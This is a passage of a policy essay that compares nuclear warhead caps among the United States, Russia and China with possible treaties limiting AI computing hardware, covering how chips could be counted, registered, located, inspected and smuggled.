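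The next day, Ryabkov said the summit might become a starting point, but that there were no grounds to expect formal talks with the United States alone or among all three countries (RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026)). No negotiations had begun by early December.

The Shenzhen declaration is weak evidence of progress. The United States, Russia and China, along with Britain and France, had already made the same statement about nuclear war in January 2022, a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. In that statement they also said they wanted progress on disarmament, which the Shenzhen declaration left out. The five have consulted regularly on nuclear matters for more than 15 years without agreeing on any limits.

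### Why a total cap looks different from Beijing

A ceiling roughly fair to the United States and Russia would not suit China, whose stockpile is about a sixth of the American one. The table shows several arrangements applied to the 2026 estimates, excluding retired warheads.

| Arrangement | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present numbers | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Equal ceiling of 3,000 | Must cut 700 | Must cut 1,400 | May add 2,380 |
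| Equal ceiling of 1,000 | Must cut 2,700 | Must cut 3,400 | May add 380 |
| Exchange described by Trump | Cuts 2,000, leaving 1,700 | Not stated | Stops at 620 |

A freeze would legally bind China to a smaller arsenal than those of the United States and Russia just as it is building up. An equal ceiling of 3,000 warheads, by contrast, would not restrict China for at least a decade, since the Pentagon expects it to have about 1,500 in 2035, while the United States and Russia would have to start dismantling theirs. The United States would also face up to 6,000 Russian and Chinese warheads with 3,000 of its own. That would trouble American planners who already want larger forces to deter both countries at once.

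An equal ceiling of 1,000 warheads would start to restrict China in about 2030 if DiNanno's forecast is right, but it would require the United States and Russia to give up around three quarters of their stockpiles. Negotiators could instead give China a separate ceiling, between 620 and the American one. China would have to accept a lower limit than its rivals, and critics in Washington would say the treaty had approved its buildup.

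China's government has usually avoided these choices by refusing to negotiate. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said on 6 February that China would not join nuclear disarmament talks "at this stage" and that the two largest powers had to cut first. He also urged Washington to accept Putin's offer to keep the New START limits, which would have restricted China's rivals but not China. China proposes instead that nuclear-armed states promise one another not to use nuclear weapons first. It already makes that promise, whereas the United States has long kept the option of first use to protect its allies.

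Disputes over Taiwan have interrupted even modest talks between the United States and China. Officials from the two countries discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China ended the discussions in July 2024, citing American arms sales to the island. In 2026 American and Chinese officials met quietly on the sidelines of other meetings, mainly to discuss American accusations that China had tested nuclear weapons.

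The most specific hint of what China might want in return comes from Trump. On the morning of the Shenzhen summit, he told Fox News that he would like China to stop building nuclear weapons. He said the Chinese answer was "okay, we'll [stop], but will you reduce your nuclear weapons by 2,000 weapons?" (the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026)). Trump said such a cut would be hard for him. After the meeting, he told Reuters that Xi agreed with the concept of limiting nuclear weapons, but that it was very hard for a country with 4,000 of them to say it would "give up half" (The Straits Times' *Trump says after talks with Xi and Putin* (2026)).

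Trump may have been paraphrasing a general Chinese argument, and China does not appear to have confirmed the request. If it was a real proposal, it would be an advance on refusing to talk, because it contains a number that the United States could negotiate over. It is also less drastic than it sounds, because the United States could give up all 1,830 of its reserve strategic warheads and 170 of its 200 tactical bombs without removing any warheads from missiles or bomber bases. It would still have nearly three times as many warheads as China.

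The United States would also lose almost its entire hedge against technical failure and most of the bombs it keeps for its allies. In return, China would not build the roughly 880 warheads that the Pentagon expects it to add by 2035. Nobody outside China could easily check that it had stopped adding warheads, because it keeps nearly all of them in storage. If Russia made no cuts, it would have 4,400 warheads to the American 1,700, so no American president could accept the exchange unless Russia joined it.

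A limit on deployed warheads would hardly affect China. To restrict China, a treaty would have to count stored warheads, which would require the disclosures China has most reason to avoid.

In his published statement at Shenzhen, Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons but did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates. The omission might mean that China is slightly more open to negotiating, or only that Xi, as the host, did not want to lecture his guests.

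### What NATO allies told interviewers in 2021

American negotiators would also have to keep their allies' support. In the spring and summer of 2021, William Alberque and colleagues interviewed officials and independent experts from 11 European NATO countries, as well as staff at NATO headquarters, for *Everything Counts*. The interviewees spoke anonymously and did not represent their governments.

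They broadly supported limiting the Russian warheads that New START left out. Those from countries farther west were keener on arms control, while those closer to Russia emphasized deterrence more and worried that Moscow would gain at NATO's expense. All of them considered intrusive verification necessary, and one preferred "no deal to any bad deal". Their verification requirement is hard to reconcile with the minimal inspections Sokov thinks Russia would accept.

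The interviewees all agreed that NATO should not bargain over the basing of American bombs in Europe, though they expected Russia to demand it. A total cap would be easier for them to accept than a limit on tactical weapons alone, because the United States could keep the bombs and make its cuts elsewhere. But several interviewees wanted NATO to withdraw its 1997 statement about nuclear weapons in new member states. Withdrawing it would rule out the eastern inspections that Sokov hoped to offer Russia.

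Nearly all the interviewees opposed a limit that applied only in Europe, since Russia could move warheads in and out of the region. One said such a limit would destroy NATO's credibility with its partners in Asia. Almost all thought China should stay out of the first negotiations, and all but one wanted to leave out Britain and France as well. One called it hypocritical of the first Trump administration to demand China's participation while excluding Britain and France.

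Few interviewees had thought about what inspections would mean for their own countries. Some from countries that had hosted Russian inspectors under the INF Treaty did not know that the agreements allowing those visits existed. Governments that host American bombs neither confirm nor deny it, and an inspection could force them to do one or the other. One interviewee proposed opening every NATO country to inspection, so that a visit would not reveal which ones had bombs. This would also give NATO a basis for demanding inspections in Belarus.

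Many interviewees wanted Washington to consult them before and after each round of talks, and one complained that during the New START negotiations Washington had presented allies with decisions it had already made. These views date from before the invasion of Ukraine. Pomper and colleagues expected the war to strengthen support for keeping the bombs and to deepen some allies' doubts about any agreement with Russia.

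### Did demanding everything cost the limits already in hand?

In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Kimball argues that Trump gave up existing limits and got nothing in return. He writes that Trump let New START expire without trying to negotiate a successor, turned down Putin's offer and still had no talks with Russia or China ten months later. Two days before the treaty expired, Gottemoeller warned the Senate that if Washington ignored the offer and began its own buildup, Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could.

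DiNanno replies that New START had become a one-sided restraint on the United States. He told the Geneva conference that it covered almost all deployed American nuclear forces but "only a fraction of Russia's much larger stockpile". This compares deployed American weapons with Russia's whole stockpile, although the treaty covered similar shares of both countries' stockpiles. He had a better case on the kinds of weapon involved, because many of Russia's uncounted warheads threatened NATO allies at short range. The United States had its large reserve, but that is little help to an ally worried about a limited nuclear strike.

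His argument about China is stronger. The treaty did not cover Chinese warheads, and its limits would eventually have prevented the United States from deploying more of its own in response. But Putin offered to keep the limits for only one year, which the Pentagon could have spent preparing to add warheads. Refusing would have made military sense if the United States had wanted to exceed the limits in 2026, and Lavrov said in February that he saw no sign of that.

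The Trump administration might have hoped that ending the limits would make Russia more willing to discuss all its warheads, but so far that has not happened. Ryabkov was as discouraging in November 2026 as he had been in June. However, ten months is a short time in arms control, and a three-way negotiation would have been slow under any policy.

The charge is also easy to overstate. Russia had already stopped inspections and data exchanges, and Putin's offer would not have restored them. If Lavrov told the truth, both countries were still respecting the treaty's limits after it expired. Talks stopped because of the war in Ukraine, not because of the American demand for a wider agreement. Washington ended the dialogue in 2022 over the invasion, and Russia rejected the 2023 American offer over Western support for Ukraine.

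On balance, Kimball is right about the 2026 decision. The United States could have accepted the offer and still sought a total cap, and it has gained nothing visible by refusing. DiNanno shows why the old limits were not enough, but does not show why they had to end before Washington had something better.

Kimball now wants the five powers to freeze the size of their nuclear forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and promise not to load more warheads onto the systems they have. Satellites could check much of the freeze, and the promise would cover uploading, which worries Russia. But China would object to freezing the size of its forces for the same reason it would object to freezing its warheads. A US-Russian version would be easier to arrange. Putin's offer covered the year after New START expired, so Trump could still accept it until February 2027.

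## From limiting running AI clusters to limiting all AI chips

No treaty limits the computing power that countries use for artificial intelligence. Researchers who study how such a treaty might work often look to nuclear arms control, because both would involve counting hardware. The hardware would be AI chips, which are processors built for training or running large AI models. Negotiators could limit large clusters, in which many chips are linked to work on one job, or they could limit every AI chip in a country, including chips that are stored, idle, older or scattered among small sites. The choice resembles the one between New START's limit on deployed warheads and a cap on all warheads.

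Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reviews three types of nuclear agreement and concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI treaty need not be harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. Governments would need ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and an initial, incomplete inspection system that they could expand quickly. But inspectors have not managed to count stored warheads under any nuclear agreement, so Baker's conclusion is more encouraging for a limit on clusters than for a limit on all chips. The paper also dealt with AI development that used thousands of chips, and the largest site now has the equivalent of more than a million.

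### How much a limit on the largest sites would cover

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. The next four have 1,019,000, 818,000, 770,000 and 769,000, for a total of about 4.85 million across the five sites.

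The world total is harder to estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025 and about 20 million by the end of that year. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, which implies about 31 million by then. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued through the autumn, the total sold reached roughly 45 million by early December. Chips take perhaps one or two quarters to start running after they are sold, so about 29 to 37 million were probably running by then.

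The table uses these rough totals. The 46 percent is from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which gives a range of 30 to 79 percent.

| Sites covered by the limit | Million H100-equivalents | Share of running capacity | Share of all chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 alone | 1.5 | 4–5% | 3% |
| Five largest | 4.9 | 13–17% | 11% |
| All 99 that Epoch AI tracks | 13–17 | 46% | 30–38% |

A limit on the five largest sites would miss most of the world's AI computing power, while one on all 99 sites would cover about a third of the chips sold, close to the share of the American and Russian stockpiles that New START covered.

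Most of the chips outside the 99 sites are probably already running in places that Epoch AI does not track, whereas most of the warheads outside New START were in storage. Several million more chips are in warehouses, at server assemblers or awaiting installation. Few owners would keep chips idle on purpose, because chips lose value quickly.

The five largest sites are all in the United States. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 (Cottier 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). A threshold that covered only those five sites would therefore restrict American companies but not Horinger, much as a cap on nonstrategic warheads alone would restrict almost only Russia.

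A fixed threshold would also become outdated quickly. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest known site in September 2024 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site drawing 100 megawatts would now have about 118,000 if it had as much computing power per megawatt as Colossus 2. Epoch AI warns that it can easily miss sites below 100 megawatts, so it could now miss one more powerful than the largest known site of two years ago.

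### How quickly uncounted chips could be put to use

Chips already running in small sites need no installation, and their owner can reassign them by changing the software. Small sites lack fast connections to one another, which matter most when thousands of chips train a single model and have to exchange results constantly. Distance makes such training harder but not impossible. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers.

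Running a finished model is easier to spread out than training one, because each copy can work on a few chips without waiting for the others, so a limit on large clusters would do little to restrict the number of copies a country could run. Running models is a large part of what AI companies do with their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power in 2025 to serve users and the rest for research and training.

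Chips in storage take longer to bring into use. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to get delivered hardware working and earning money, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. That is about as fast as loading stored weapons onto bombers, and much faster than loading warheads onto land-based missiles. But it requires a building with enough power and cooling. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

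Stored chips need powered buildings, just as reserve warheads need missiles and bombers. A country with ten million stored chips and nowhere to plug them in could not use them soon. A cluster limit could therefore restrict the power capacity of large sites as well as the chips in them. Pifer wanted to combine his limit on deployed warheads with cuts to missiles and bombers for the same reason. The restriction would work less well for chips, because a country could spread them over many ordinary data centers and factories that already have power.

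### Choosing the chip and the unit

A limit on all AI chips would need to define which processors count. Epoch AI's sales figures leave out gaming processors and the chips in self-driving cars, although a good gaming processor can run a fairly large model. Counting gaming processors would bring millions of households into an arms control treaty. Leaving them out would be tolerable at first, since they are awkward to link in large numbers, but the treaty would need a performance threshold to stop companies from relabeling AI chips to avoid the limit.

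It is easier to decide when a chip begins to exist than when a warhead does. A factory makes the processor on a silicon wafer, and another plant packages it with its memory. Counting could start when the packaged chip passes its final test and end when inspectors watch it being crushed. Nobody has to protect a secret design during destruction, so chips need not wait years to be destroyed, as warheads do for dismantlement at Pantex.

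Choosing the unit to limit is more difficult. Chips are simple to count, but they improve so fast that the count soon becomes a poor measure of computing power. According to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it supplies to Google, rose by about 65 percent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their combined computing power doubled. Under a cap on the number of chips, a company could replace a million H100s with a million of Google's TPUv7 chips and have 2.3 times the computing power.

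The alternative is to multiply the number of chips by their performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this with a simple formula:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the H100's speed. Two governments could calculate the figure from published specifications without inspecting anything. Warheads have no such public measure, which is one reason a total cap would count a small interceptor warhead the same as a large strategic one.

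Chip designers can still exploit the formula. When American export rules limited processing speed, Nvidia made the H20 for China, with about 15 percent of the H100's 8-bit speed but roughly 20 percent faster memory. Memory speed often matters more than processing speed for running a finished model. A treaty that counted an H20 as 0.15 of an H100 would encourage companies to build more chips like it. The choice of measure also makes a large difference to Li's growth figures, in which capacity grew 2.6 times in one year by the 8-bit measure and 4.6 times by an index that also reflects memory and communication between chips.

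Negotiators could use the higher of two scores, one for training and one for running models. They would also have to revise the scores as designs change, ideally through a technical committee, because a formula fixed in the treaty text could be outdated within a few years.

### Setting a ceiling on a growing stock

A freeze is the simplest ceiling for warheads because the American and Russian stockpiles are fairly stable, but the stock of AI chips is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for Nvidia sales puts the typical lifespan of a chip at three to six years. If governments had frozen the stock at its mid-2026 level of 31 million H100-equivalents, companies would need about 5 to 10 million a year as replacements. They bought about 19 million in the year to mid-2026, so a freeze would have cut sales by roughly half to three quarters, in an industry whose yearly investment is approaching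 $1 trillion.

Governments could choose a rising ceiling instead. If they let the total grow by half each year from 45 million, it would reach about 100 million after two years, compared with about 300 million if it kept growing 2.6-fold a year. This would be easier to accept than a freeze, but governments would have to agree on a growth rate as well as a starting level, and each would suspect the other of choosing the rate that suited its own factories.

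Dividing the total between countries raises the same problem with China as a warhead cap. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. At those shares, the mid-2026 total would be split into about 22 million chips for the United States and 3 million for China. A freeze would lock in an American lead of seven to one, close to the six-to-one lead in warheads. An equal ceiling of 10 million would require the United States to give up more than half of its chips and allow China to triple its own.

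The Chinese figure is also less certain than the American one. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, calls the question unanswered and tries to answer it by adding up chips from every possible source. A ceiling based on an outside estimate would invite disputes about the starting number, so China would have to declare its own total.

### Declaring and locating the chips

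Yonadav Shavit suggested a way to do this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a plan for checking compliance with rules on training large models. Governments would keep a directory of who owns each high-end chip and watch the supply chain so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock. Inspectors could then check a random sample of chips.

Companies already have most of the records for such a registry. Nvidia and Google know what they ordered from their manufacturers, and large buyers track their hardware for accounting and maintenance. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so their declarations would cover most of it. The rest would be harder to register, because older chips pass through resellers and many owners are small.

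Errors in the first declaration would matter less for chips than for warheads. Monitoring the gates of Russia's warhead plants would leave an initial error of 1,000 warheads in place indefinitely. Suppose a chip registry had started in mid-2025 and missed 2 million of the 12 million H100-equivalents sold by then. If it recorded every later sale, the missing chips would have fallen from 17 percent of the total to 6 percent within a year. Most of them would wear out by the early 2030s. Under a strict ceiling, the missing share would fall more slowly because the total would stop growing, but the missing chips would still wear out.

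Companies would not want rivals to know where they keep their chips or who rents them. They could protect this information with the sealed declarations designed for warheads.

A chip can also help prove where it is. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, 2024) describes a method based on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Using several servers can narrow the area further. This would be enough to show that a chip sold to Singapore had not gone to Shanghai, but not to identify the building it was in.

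The method only works for chips that are switched on and connected, so it misses chips in storage and chips in clusters that their owner has cut off from the internet. Inspectors can therefore use location checks to confirm that declared chips are still in the right country, but not to count a reserve. If a chip stopped responding, inspectors would have to visit to find out whether it was broken, stored or gone.

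American lawmakers took up the idea as a way to enforce export controls. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a way to verify the location of exported advanced chips. Exporters would also have to report diverted chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that checks a chip's location.

A law of this kind would be useful practice for a treaty but would fall well short of one. It would apply only to exports, so it would leave out chips in the United States, where more than two thirds of the world's AI computing power has gone. The results would go to the American government, which China would be unlikely to accept as a neutral verifier. China would also have reason to fear that a feature for locating chips could be used to disable them.

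### Checking chips in person

Inspectors at a data center have an easier job than inspectors at a warhead depot. They can take a chip out of its rack, read its identifier and test how fast it runs. Nvidia sells the same model to thousands of customers, so inspecting a chip reveals little that is secret. Inspectors therefore don't need an information barrier or a reference warhead, and they can check a large random sample. If 5 percent of the chips on a long list were missing, 60 random checks would find at least one missing chip 95 percent of the time.

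Inspectors should not rely on a chip's label. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice described a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Workers in the United States had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company. An identifier stored in the chip itself is much harder to replace.

The secrets in a running cluster are in what the chips are doing, and a visitor with access might steal a model worth billions of dollars or read customers' data. To verify a cap on the number of chips, inspectors could avoid most of this risk by checking a few machines that the operator had first taken offline and wiped. Checking what a cluster is used for is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identified six largely independent ways to do it, including security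 features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and programs for whistleblowers, but many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been tested against someone determined to cheat.

Inspectors can therefore verify a total cap by counting chips, which they can do with existing methods. A limit on clusters can be harder to verify, even though it may look less demanding, because inspectors have to learn something about the computation itself if the limit is meant to restrict particular kinds of training.

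### Finding undeclared chips

Large sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI's researchers identify them in satellite images by their outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the area, found freshly cleared land and matched the buildings to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They also use construction and air quality permits, which are often public in the United States but less often elsewhere.

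Estimating how many chips are inside is less reliable. Epoch AI expects its estimate of the power capacity of a site's computing equipment to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. It once overestimated a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Some Amazon buildings that can hold tens of thousands of chips have no obvious outdoor cooling. The estimates also change quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts on 6 November, and within weeks the group's figure was 1,246. Under a ceiling, a difference of that size would cause a serious dispute.

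Small sites are much easier to hide. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing capacity, 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 8.5 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use. Governments have better satellites than Epoch AI and can also use electricity records and informants, but they can't tell from satellite images which of thousands of industrial buildings contains a few racks of chips.

Smuggling into China is the best evidence of how well chips escape control when demand is strong. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into the country in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI later made a somewhat higher estimate, based mainly on indictments and press reports. The true number is very uncertain, as the width of the CNAS range shows, and indictments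 cover only the smugglers who were caught.

If the median estimate of 140,000 is right, smuggled chips were about 2 percent of the roughly 7 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2024. A cap on national totals in the tens of millions could tolerate an error of that size, as a high warhead cap could tolerate 200 hidden warheads. But smuggling on that scale would be a serious problem for a ban on secret large clusters, because 140,000 chips would have been enough to build a cluster larger than any known at the start of 2024.

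The smuggling figures may overstate how hard a treaty would be to enforce, because the Chinese government has had no duty to stop the trade. Under a treaty it would have that duty, and buyers could not operate openly. But a government that wanted to cheat could help the smugglers.

Monitoring production is the most promising check, and the nuclear comparison is least useful here, because the chip industry is so concentrated. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI processors. ASML of the Netherlands is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory they need. Monitors at a few dozen plants could count most new chips as they left. Russia could probably rebuild some warheads in a secret workshop, but a secret plant for advanced chips would cost billions of dollars and need foreign machines that require regular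 servicing.

Monitors would have to count every processor die leaving a plant, not just record who ordered it. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies that ended up with Huawei, which American rules barred TSMC from supplying. Huawei had ordered them through other companies, so customer names would have deceived monitors too, but a full count would have included the dies. The larger gap is in China, whose own factories make Huawei's chips. A cap would need monitors in those plants as well, and China would be opening them while it was still trying to catch up.

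### Whose chips are they?

Warheads belong to governments, which can order officers to count them and let inspectors in. AI chips mostly belong to private companies, and nearly all have civilian uses. A government would need a domestic law before it could declare them, and companies would lobby against a ceiling or challenge it in court. Owners would also ask for exemptions, and some, such as hospitals that use chips to read scans, would have a strong case.

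Companies also rent chips, so ownership doesn't always show who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to the companies that own them, but OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. American export rules generally permit Chinese companies to rent chips in other countries. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves these chips out because they never enter China.

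A treaty could assign each chip to the country where it is, the country of its owner or the country of its user:

- Counting by location is easiest to verify, because the host government can admit inspectors. But a Chinese company could get around China's ceiling by renting chips in Malaysia, and an American company could build there.
- Counting by owner would stop American companies from moving their chips abroad to avoid the ceiling. It would miss rented capacity, and owners could set up foreign subsidiaries.
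- Counting by user comes closest to what governments care about. But rental contracts are often secret, and a customer can change in minutes.

It is probably best to count chips by location and separately require cloud companies to report large foreign customers. Countries that host many rented chips would then have to join the treaty, or members would have to stop exporting chips to them. Two governments could agree on a warhead cap by themselves, at least at first. The United States and China could start a chip cap, but they would soon need cooperation from Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and the countries that host data centers.

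### The case for counting only large clusters

These difficulties are a good argument for leaving small sites alone. Large clusters are visible, belong to a handful of companies, and are used to train the most capable models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study of where such machines are and who owns them, finds that the computing power used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. If the danger comes mainly from the next large training run, a limit on clusters would target it while sparing universities, hospitals and small companies. Governments could also agree on it sooner. The first nuclear treaties limited silos and submarines for similar reasons, and they were worth having even though they left most warheads uncounted.

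The weakness of this case is that a company can divide a cluster. With a threshold of 118,000 H100-equivalents, it could spread a million H100-equivalents across nine sites, none of which would count. Better software for training across sites would reduce the disadvantage of dividing the cluster. Lowering the threshold makes evasion harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would cover any set of chips with more power than 16 H100s. To avoid being covered, the same company would need 62,500 sites.

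The draft treaty covers clusters but comes close to counting every chip. Although it would track chips and monitor their production, its numerical limits apply to the computation used to train a model, and they are low enough to halt the development of more capable AI. Few governments would accept that now. The same counting method would work equally well with a milder limit, since the threshold for declaring a cluster can differ from the threshold for restricting it.

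Governments that want a limit soon would do best to restrict only large clusters and register all new AI chips, whatever their intended use. The register would show whether chips were accumulating outside the restricted sites. It would also provide a declared starting number for a later cap on all chips, which the 2020 warhead freeze lacked. Starting early would leave fewer unregistered chips to track down. A register of new chips begun in mid-2025 would have covered about 60 percent of the world's AI computing power a year later, without any search for older chips.
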